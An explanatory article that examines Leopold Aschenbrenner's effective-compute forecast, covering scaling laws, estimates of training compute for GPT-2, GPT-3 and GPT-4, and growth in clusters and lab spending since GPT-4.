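# Effective compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and the projection of automated AI research by 2027

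## What effective compute means and what was projected from it

Effective compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to train an AI model, multiplied by the savings from better algorithms and data. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have increased both since 2019, so a measure that left one out would miss much of the progress. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, used effective compute to make a forecast in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first part of *Situational Awareness*. He added up the growth in effective compute from OpenAI's GPT-2 to its GPT-4, extended the trend to the end of 2027, and concluded that by then AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher.

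### Training compute

Compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, excluding failed runs and side experiments.

A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. In pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, the model processes text split into fragments called tokens. A token averages about 0.7 of a word, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training software then adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable.

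The usual shortcut for the cost comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out the correction takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens therefore needs about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

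With numbers this large, people count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, two OOMs a factor of a hundred, and half an OOM a factor of about 3.2. OOMs are logarithms, so adding them is the same as multiplying the factors they represent.

### What more compute buys

Researchers score a model's predictions with a number called the loss. They take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average over a large body of text. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 means, roughly, that the model gives the right token a probability of 13.5%, and a loss of 1.9 raises that to 15%. Even a drop this small can matter, because models learn to predict the easy tokens first, and further improvement depends more and more on knowing a fact, doing a sum or following an argument.

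Kaplan and colleagues trained many models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell along smooth curves called power laws, or scaling laws. With plenty of data, doubling the parameters multiplied the loss by 0.95. With compute as the limit, and well spent, ten times as much multiplied it by about 0.89. For parameters and data together they fitted

L(N, D) = [(N₀/N)^(α/β) + D₀/D]^β

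with α about 0.076, β about 0.095, and N₀ and D₀ as constants. If a developer enlarges the model and keeps the same text, the second term takes over and the loss stops falling. More text for the same small model runs into the first term in the same way.

This formula lets the loss sink to zero, which cannot be right, as Kaplan and colleagues noted themselves: people do not write predictably enough. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, put in a floor. They trained over 400 models and fitted

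L(N, D) = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

with new exponents. L₀ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would suffer, the second term is the penalty for a model of limited size, and the third is the penalty for limited training text.

Hoffmann and colleagues also disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how to divide additional compute between model size and training text. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed most of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for all runs, which made short runs perform worse than they could have. To test their answer, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, using the same compute as the older Gopher, which had 280 billion,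 but more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests.

The constants in the 2022 paper were wrong, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself had 20. The fitting software had stopped too early, and rounding had made things worse. The corrected version is

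L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it agrees with the ratio of about 20. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, had fewer than two tokens per parameter. Its data penalty on this formula is 0.13 and its size penalty 0.06, so it was short of text far more than of parameters. Developers no longer treat 20 as a target in any case. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the ratio is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget, and many developers deliberately go far past it to get a small model that is cheap to run.

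The corrected formula also shows how slowly loss falls with scale. It gives a loss of 1.974 for Chinchilla and 1.886 for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training text, which requires a hundred times the compute. The typical probability of the right token rises from about 13.9% to 15.2%. None of this follows from a theorem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats a scaling law as a local empirical fit whose slope can differ from one training regime to another.

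Within those limits the fits have predicted well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss, based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's pass rate on a set of short programming problems from runs a thousand times smaller, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group, and the company conceded that some abilities remain hard to predict.

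### Counting better methods as extra compute

So far the method has stayed the same while the compute grew. Suppose now that a laboratory plots ability against training compute for its old method, invents a better one, and plots again. The new curve lies to the left of the old, because the new method reaches any given ability with less compute. The size of that shift is the compute-equivalent gain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, multiplies this gain by training compute to get effective compute:

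E = A × C

log₁₀ E = log₁₀ A + log₁₀ C

Here C is again training compute, and A is the compute-equivalent gain over a chosen reference method. If a laboratory uses ten times the compute of its last model and a method three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 30 times. That is about 1.5 OOMs, with 1 from compute and about 0.5 from the method. The new model should perform about as well as one trained with the old method on 30 times the compute.

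C can be looked up, at least in principle. A depends on how much compute the old method would have needed, which is hypothetical, and often nobody has trained the old method at anything like the relevant size. Better training data raises A just as better algorithms do, so Epoch AI considers the common term "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer. Using a single value of A also assumes that the two curves run parallel, with the same gain at every scale.

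### GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 40 gigabytes of web text. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI showed it continuing a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. It took a few tries to get a good sample, and some of the bad ones described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

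GPT-3 followed in 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. It wasn't trained specifically to add, but according to Brown and colleagues, when given a few worked examples it got every two-digit addition right, 80% of three-digit additions, and only about a quarter of four-digit additions. A version with 13 billion parameters, also not trained specifically to add, got only about half of the two-digit additions right.

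OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 without disclosing its size or training compute. It reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. GPT-4's reported percentile was probably too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis that put it at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th among qualified attorneys. Even those lower percentiles were a large advance on GPT-2, whose notable achievement four years earlier had been a readable page about unicorns.

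Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary schooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler. He called the analogy highly imperfect, and GPT-4's test results don't match those of any high schooler. In the same set of tests, it scored near the 88th percentile on the law school admission test but below the 5th on Codeforces, a site for competitive programming, and it solved 3 of 45 hard coding problems. The analogy still matters because the forecast uses it to measure progress.

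### Aschenbrenner and his claim

According to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, Aschenbrenner entered Columbia University at fifteen and graduated as valedictorian in 2021, at nineteen. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, by his account because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. That June he published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* and launched an investment fund of the same name.

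Aschenbrenner claimed that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would happen again. He saw training compute growing by about half an order of magnitude a year and algorithmic efficiency by about as much. He also expected gains from what he calls "unhobbling", which includes further training after pretraining, tools, software that lets a model act as an agent, and more time to think. Extending these trends over the four years after GPT-4, he projected roughly another 100,000-fold rise in effective compute by the end of 2027, and with it a second leap as large as the one from preschooler to smart high schooler. He found it "strikingly plausible" that the resulting models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. This is also what he means by artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could fully automate his own job or his friends' jobs.

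He has since invested heavily in this view. The fund grew to $45 billion, much of it borrowed against, and nearly collapsed in July 2026 when chip stocks fell. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, reports that it survived with about $10 billion and kept its stake in Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Singh, in *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks*, notes that by mid-November the fund was reporting public positions again, worth $1.58 billion at the end of September. Aschenbrenner is married to the chief of staff of Anthropic's chief executive, and he gains when investors share his expectations. But the July losses came from borrowing and stock prices, so they are weak evidence against his forecast of what AI will be able to do. His record on the industry's growth is good. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is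 wacky—and important*, a commentary in the Hindustan Times, credits the 2024 essay with more or less predicting the current AI build-out.

He has not moved the date back. In a letter to investors of 24 November 2026, described in Mint's *From Nvidia to gold*, he expects Claude to automate 95% of Anthropic's research work by November 2027, and three years' worth of progress within twelve months in 2027. The 95% threshold, which covers research work at one company, differs somewhat from the one he set in 2024, when he wrote of fully doing a researcher's job.

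### What has to hold

The New Atlantis reduces the argument to two expectations, each of which contains several assumptions. The first is that effective compute can rise by another five orders of magnitude on a similar timescale, and the second is that abilities will rise with it as they did before.

1. The jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was as large as Aschenbrenner thinks. Since OpenAI withheld the figures for GPT-4, his starting point is an outside estimate.
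2. Laboratories go on increasing training compute by about half an OOM a year, and somebody goes on paying for it.
3. Algorithmic efficiency keeps pace, and it makes sense to multiply it by compute as if the two were independent. The rate itself is very uncertain. Epoch AI's newsletter offers a best guess of tenfold a year for all software progress in training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times.
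4. Either the supply of text holds out, or laboratories learn to get more from the same text. Aschenbrenner concedes "a very real chance" that progress stalls here.
5. Post-training gains turn a chatbot that answers at once into an agent that can work on a project for weeks. He found these gains the hardest to quantify, and left them out of his figure for effective compute.
6. An equal step in effective compute brings an equal step in ability, and that step is enough to get from a smart high schooler to an AI researcher.

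The sixth matters most and has the least measurement behind it. Scaling laws do not establish it, and they predict diminishing reductions in loss. On the corrected formula, the first hundredfold increase in compute beyond Chinchilla lowers the loss by 0.088, and the second lowers it by only 0.039. Aschenbrenner replies that performance on actual tasks also follows regular trends when plotted on the right scale, and he cites OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's programming performance. This is a fair answer to the objection that only loss scales, but it does not establish where an AI researcher would sit on such a graph. A trend fitted to short programming exercises can show that the next model will solve more of them, but not how many OOMs separate solving them from choosing a research question, running the experiments for a month and noticing that one of them was misconceived.

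## How the training compute of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 is estimated

Situational Awareness starts its comparison of GPT-2 with GPT-4 from estimates of training compute that it credits to Epoch AI. The estimates are about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, about 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3, and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. The GPT-3 estimate is nearly exact because OpenAI published the inputs needed to calculate it. One important input is missing for GPT-2, and almost all of them are missing for GPT-4.

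### Counting the operations

One way to estimate training compute is to count operations with the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why working out the correction takes twice as many operations as making the prediction. At every layer, the software calculates how the error depends on the layer's own parameters and how it depends on what the layer received from the one before, so that the correction can continue backwards. Each of these calculations takes about as many operations as the prediction did.

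To use the rule, you need the number of parameters, the size of the training text and the number of epochs, which are complete passes through the text. Repeated tokens count every time, so a model that goes through 10 billion tokens 20 times has a D of 200 billion.

*Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how it fills in its database, makes an exception for mixture-of-experts models, and this matters for GPT-4. These models use only some of their parameters to process any given token, so N should include only those active parameters, which can be far fewer than the total.

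### Multiplying out the hardware

The other method ignores the model and looks at the machines:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × training time

Peak speed is on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak used for training. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and some of the work can't be divided evenly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

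OpenAI reported, for example, that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days, meaning the work that 2,500 of Nvidia's V100 chips do in a day. A V100 peaks at 125 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation, and with 86,400 seconds in a day the result is

2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

That peak speed applies only to numbers stored in 16 bits, and the chip is much slower with 32-bit numbers. If a developer doesn't disclose the number format, the estimate can be off by several times. Epoch AI puts the possible error at a factor of four for MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the format.

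When a developer publishes all the relevant details, the two methods agree well. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP from the hardware and 8.4 × 10²³ from counting operations, a difference of 9%. Epoch AI prefers counting when possible because the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilisation.

### GPT-3

OpenAI published both inputs for GPT-3: 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. At six operations per parameter, each token costs 1.05 trillion operations. For the whole run that makes

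6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI lists 3.1 × 10²³ in its table of models, and Aschenbrenner rounds this to 3 × 10²³.

The hardware method is less useful for GPT-3. The same table lists 10,000 chips. If all of them were V100s running at the 25% utilisation that Epoch AI cites for this model, training would have taken just under 12 days. *GPT-4 Predictions*, a forecast from before GPT-4's release, assumed about twice the speed per chip and a 30-day run, and concluded that about 2,000 V100s would have been enough. Neither calculation checks the total compute, because both start from that total, one to find the duration and the other to find the number of chips. An independent check would require the run's actual duration, but the estimate has little need of one because N and D are both published.

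### GPT-2

OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's parameter count (1.5 billion) and the size of its training text (40 gigabytes), but not how many times the model went through that text.

The size of the text in tokens is only mildly uncertain. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026), which describes attempts to train GPT-2-style models at home, assumes four bytes per token and gets 10 billion tokens. A single pass would then have taken 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, a small fraction of any published estimate. The rest of the estimate depends on the number of passes. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki, 2019) lists this number for GPT-2 as "Not reported (20 or 100)" and gives the corresponding training tokens per parameter as 106 or 530. Thomas worked back from a report on another training run to get about 42 passes, but warned that the numbers were shaky.

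| Source | Passes through the text | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Komatsuzaki, low case | 20 | 159 billion | 1.4 × 10²¹ |
| Epoch AI's current figure | about 21 (implied) | 211 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| Thomas | about 42 | 420 billion | 3.8 × 10²¹ |
| Situational Awareness | about 44 (implied) | 444 billion | 4 × 10²¹ |
| Komatsuzaki, high case | 100 | 795 billion | 7.2 × 10²¹ |

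(The implied passes assume 10 billion tokens of text; Komatsuzaki's ratios imply closer to 8 billion.)

Epoch AI's database now lists 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2, less than half the figure in the essay. OpenAI has not disclosed enough to show which is closer. The gap is equivalent to the difference between 20-odd and 40-odd passes over the training text, and neither would have been unusual in 2019. Many papers of the period did not report the number of passes, and Komatsuzaki thought it reasonable to assume between 10 and 200.

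According to Epoch AI, GPT-2 processed about 210 billion tokens, fairly close to GPT-3's 300 billion, so nearly all of GPT-3's additional compute came from the larger model. The design hardly changed. In a post quoted by Willison, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, says the only difference he could think of was that GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time instead of 1,024.

### GPT-4

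OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training compute and the make-up of its training data, citing competition and safety. Public information about these comes mainly from leaks. In 2023 SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, published details gathered from many sources about the parameter count, the number of training tokens and the training infrastructure.

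*GPT-4 Tokens*, an unofficial page of leaked details, describes a run on about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips that lasted 90 to 100 days at a utilisation of 32–36%. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Taking the middle of both ranges, 95 days (8.2 million seconds) and 34%, the hardware method gives

25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 8.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The page itself gives 2.15 × 10²⁵. It attributes the low utilisation partly to the many failures that forced OpenAI to restart from saved copies of the model. Under Epoch AI's preferred definition of utilisation, work repeated after a restart counts as wasted time and adds nothing to the training compute.

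In *A Really Big Computer*, the programmer George Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), assumed the same 25,000 chips and about 90 days of training, and got 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. He did not state a utilisation, but his result implies about 50%. Two estimates that assume the same hardware and duration can therefore still differ by 40%.

Counting operations gives a similar total. According to secondhand reports, GPT-4 processed 13 trillion tokens. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ by six and then by 13 trillion gives about 276 billion parameters used for each token. The whole model would be considerably larger if it is a mixture of experts, as outsiders generally believe. The agreement between the two methods is weak confirmation because the token count and the chip count both trace back to the same leaks, and errors in those leaks could make both estimates wrong.

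Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. *Compute-intensive models*, a 2025 snapshot of a database with the same central value, gives a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10²⁴ to 4.4 × 10²⁵, which matches the range in Aschenbrenner's table when rounded. Ordinary assumptions can produce either end of this interval. Some outsiders believed that OpenAI had used only 10,000 A100s, which would deliver 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30% utilisation over 100 days. The full 25,000 chips at 50% for 130 days would deliver 4.4 × 10²⁵. The inputs can also offset each other. For example, 10,000 chips at 40% for six months would deliver about 2 × 10²⁵, almost the same as the leaked run.

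Epoch AI also labels its GPT-4 entry "speculative", which in its database means an uncertainty of a factor of 31 in either direction. The label reflects whichever is least certain among a model's compute, parameters and training text. That range is far too wide for the compute alone, because its top, 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have taken the leaked cluster almost eight years. The narrower interval is therefore the better one for compute.

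When a developer discloses very little, Epoch AI's third method infers compute from the model's benchmark scores. Epoch AI tells users to exclude these estimates from any study of how benchmark scores depend on compute, because the reasoning would be circular. The same problem would arise if they were used in Aschenbrenner's argument, which infers ability from compute. The GPT-4 estimate avoids this problem because it is based on reports about hardware.

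### From GPT-2 to GPT-4: 2,000 times, 3,000 times or 11,000 times

Aschenbrenner wrote that GPT-4 used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times the raw compute of GPT-2. But his table lists about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, which gives a range of 2,000 to 10,000 times.

The difference of a thousand seems to come from rounding. The table also lists growth of about 2 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 1.5 to 2 from GPT-3 to GPT-4, which adds up to 3.5 to 4 OOMs, or about 3,200 to 10,000 times. Without rounding, the first step is 1.9 OOMs and the low estimate for the second is 1.4, which adds up to 3.3 OOMs, or 2,000 times.

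Epoch AI's current figures give a ratio of about 11,000, just above the top of Aschenbrenner's range. Most of the increase comes from the lower estimate for GPT-2. The ratio is still very uncertain. Dividing the low estimate for GPT-4 by Komatsuzaki's high estimate for GPT-2 gives about 1,100, while dividing the high estimate for GPT-4 by the low estimate for GPT-2 gives about 31,000. Both results are unlikely, since each requires two errors in opposite directions, but OpenAI's disclosures don't rule out either.

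A higher ratio strengthens the forecast in one respect, because it makes past growth look faster. But it also means that the leap from preschooler to smart high schooler took more compute, so a second leap of the same size would presumably need more too.

### Why GPT-3 came so quickly

Epoch AI estimates that training compute rose about 160 times in the 15 months between GPT-2 and GPT-3, and then 68 times in the 34 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Aschenbrenner describes the first step as an "overhang", in which OpenAI could quickly go from a smaller experiment to using an entire data centre because the computing capacity already existed. The step to GPT-4 required building a much bigger cluster first.

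Other entries in Epoch AI's table support him. GPT-2 was a small run even for its time. In 2016 Google Brain's NASv3, a system for designing neural networks, had used slightly more compute. In 2019 OpenAI used about 35 times as much compute as GPT-2 to train OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind used still more for AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. GPT-3 used only 2.8 times as much compute as AlphaStar. Komatsuzaki estimated that training GPT-2 cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a run a hundred times as expensive would still have cost OpenAI only a few million.

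By GPT-4 this slack was gone. If GPT-3 used all 10,000 V100s at 25% utilisation, the same cluster would have needed more than two years to train GPT-4. The leaked GPT-4 cluster had 2.5 times as many chips, each with 2.5 times the peak speed, and ran them at about 1.4 times the utilisation, which together gives a factor of about 8.5. The remaining factor of eight came from training for more than three months instead of 12 days. If GPT-3 ran on fewer chips for longer, the new cluster accounts for more of the increase and the longer run for less. Either way, both changes are hard to repeat indefinitely. A bigger cluster takes money and construction, and a run several times longer than three months risks producing a model that is out of date when it is finished.

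### The choice of starting point

Because of the overhang, the historical growth rate depends heavily on where the measurement starts. The table below uses compute estimates from Epoch AI, which dates each model by its publication or release. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, seven months before its release, so the last column shows the growth rate with that earlier date.

| Growth to GPT-4 from | Increase in compute | Years between releases | Growth per year | Growth per year with GPT-4 dated August 2022 |
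|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (June 2018) | 1.2 million times | 4.8 | 18.5× (1.27 OOMs) | 28× |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | 11,000 times | 4.1 | 9.8× (0.99 OOMs) | 14× |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 68 times | 2.8 | 4.5× (0.65 OOMs) | 6.7× |

The last column somewhat overstates the effect, because the older models also finished training before their release. The lag changes the rates only if it differs between models, so the rates would stay the same if every model had waited seven months. A difference of a few months has the most influence when the whole period is short.

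Errors in the compute estimates affect the annual growth rate less over longer periods. Komatsuzaki's two cases for GPT-2 differ by a factor of five, but using one rather than the other in place of Epoch AI's figure only changes the rate between GPT-2 and GPT-4 from about 7 times a year to about 10.5. Measuring from GPT-3 instead of GPT-2 cuts the rate to less than half. This shorter comparison is also more sensitive to the error range of GPT-4's estimate, which puts the rate between 3.2 and 5.9 times a year.

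GPT-3 is the better starting point for a projection, since a company can use up its spare capacity only once. The growth rate from GPT-3 onward also fits Epoch AI's finding for the largest language models from all developers. *Trends in AI* reports that their training compute has grown by a factor of 5 each year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

Aschenbrenner projected compute forward at about half an order of magnitude a year, the trend of the previous decade and a half, which multiplies compute by 100 over four years. The rate from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would have multiplied it by about 400. The rate from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would have multiplied it by about 9,000 and made his case look much stronger.

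## Growth in training compute and budgets since GPT-4

The training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) grows by a factor of 5 each year, but the cost of training them grows by a factor of only 3.5, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, last updated in November 2026. Cheaper computing accounts for the difference. The average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. The match is partly luck, because the rates cover different periods.

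Aschenbrenner's projection requires less growth than this. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, assumes that performance per dollar improves by about 35% a year. Training budgets would then have to grow 2.3 times a year for compute to grow by the projected half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times. Buyers have actually got a 49% annual improvement, and at that rate budgets would only have to grow 2.1 times a year.

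The trade press figure of 44 times a year for growth in training compute is not credible. Epoch AI's dashboard shows no rate close to that, and at that rate the largest models of mid-2025 would have used about 6,500 times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas the largest known model at that time used about 24 times as much.

### More chips, faster chips and longer runs

Growth in a training run's compute is the product of growth in the number of chips, their speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. Superintelligence's *AI supercomputers double their performance every 9 months* summarises an Epoch AI study of the leading machines, whose performance grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, and faster chips account for the remaining factor of about 1.6. Training compute grew by a factor of 5 a year, so the other factor of roughly two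 came from longer runs, better utilisation and giving one run more of the machine, none of which can double every year for long.

The growth since GPT-4 shows what happens when they stop. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, released in July 2025 by xAI (now part of SpaceX and called SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP according to Epoch AI. That is 24 times GPT-4's compute after 2.3 years, or 3.9 times a year. In February 2025 Colossus 1, xAI's data centre in Memphis, had the capacity of 200,000 H100 chips. If xAI used all of it, it had 8 times as many chips as the leaked GPT-4 cluster, and an H100 has 3.2 times the peak speed of an A100 with 16-bit numbers. Together that makes 25 times, so more and faster chips explain the whole increase. At 35% utilisation the run would have taken about 12 weeks:

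200,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.2 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

xAI has not disclosed the real length. But if this is roughly right, Grok 4's run was no longer than GPT-4's, whereas a much longer run may have supplied a large part of the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### The clusters Aschenbrenner expected and the ones companies built

Aschenbrenner extended his trend to the size, price and power demand of the largest training cluster. He started from GPT-4's cluster, which he estimated at about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The last column of the table below lists the largest data centres that Epoch AI has identified from satellite images, permits and company statements.

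| Year | Forecast size (H100-equivalents) | Forecast cost | Forecast power | Largest known data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions | 100 MW | 100,000 (Colossus 1, September 2024) |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.5 million (Colossus 2, November 2026) |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, planned for January 2028) |
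| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW | none identified |

The first two rows are very accurate. Growth of half an OOM a year from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, gives about 1.3 million H100-equivalents for November 2026, and Colossus 2 has 1.5 million. His prices are also about right. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 GW.

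The same line reaches 5 million in January 2028, so Hyperion would be about three months behind it if Meta finishes on time. Epoch AI expects no data centre to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027, so the record may hardly change until then. Epoch AI's fitted growth rate since August 2024 is 3.3 times a year, almost the same as Aschenbrenner's, but the rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 when its researchers randomly varied the data within plausible errors.

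In one respect the comparison is too favourable to him, because he was forecasting training clusters and a data centre is not necessarily one cluster. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. Each can train only on its own part. Developers can also link several sites into one cluster, but this is uncommon, and so far they have demonstrated it only at smaller scales.

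### How much of a lab's budget reaches the final run

Building a cluster also costs much more than renting one for a single training run. Aschenbrenner complained that people quoted $100 million for training GPT-4, which is roughly the cost of renting the chips for three months. He thought the relevant figure was the cost of building the cluster, about $500 million, because nobody can rent one of the world's largest clusters for just a few months and the developer also needs it for experiments and failed runs.

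OpenAI spent far more on compute in 2024 than its final training runs cost. Epoch AI estimated the spending from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). It also recorded $1 billion a year for research compute, a cost it spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which puts research compute at $2 billion and all research and development compute at $5 billion. It estimated a total of only about $500 million for the final runs of the models that OpenAI released or announced over about a year, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo.

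*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers that had to publish their spending when they went public. Final runs took a minority of spending on research and development compute at all three: 9.6% at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Their share of FLOP is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

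Anthropic's spending is now the best documented of any leading lab, because the company filed to go public in October 2026. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* splits it as follows:

- $2.38 billion for serving paying customers
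- at most $640 million for free access to Claude
- at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude

The last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware, and Anthropic's own use of Claude includes work unrelated to training. The breakdown does not give a separate figure for a final training run. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by 329%, which works out to a total of about $18.8 billion. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion of that in the third quarter, more than in the previous six months combined.

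Aschenbrenner's trend can therefore hold for clusters and budgets even if the compute used in final training runs grows more slowly. A lab that doubles its spending may put all the additional money into experiments and serving customers, as OpenAI seems to have roughly done for a while.

### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the runs of 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimated that its training run used between 40,000 and 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 35% utilisation, the low ends of both ranges give 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the high ends give 4.9 × 10²⁶. The geometric mean is about 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 11 times GPT-4's training compute. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, the run would have cost between $130 million and $1.2 billion.

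GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every earlier GPT had used more than the one before, usually about a hundred times more per whole version number. At that rate, GPT-5 would have needed around 10²⁷ FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* OpenAI had found that extra post-training on a smaller model improved its abilities more than extra pretraining did. Doing the same with a model the size of GPT-4.5 would have required experiments and data that OpenAI didn't have, and it was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute still grew, from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so the total compute used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher than for GPT-4.5, even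 though the final training run was smaller.

Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times its training compute. GPT-5 was an extreme case of this pattern. The fivefold annual growth describes the largest training runs, which did not always produce the best models. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, for example, used more than three times GPT-4's compute without clearly beating the leading models. This evidence partly weakens the forecast and partly supports it. Raw compute contributed less to the best models of 2025 than Aschenbrenner's trend implied, but those models were still far better than GPT-4, so something else contributed more.

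Epoch AI expected training compute to start growing again with GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, but Epoch AI still names Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Only guesses exist for the largest runs of 2026, and two rough calculations give an idea of their size.

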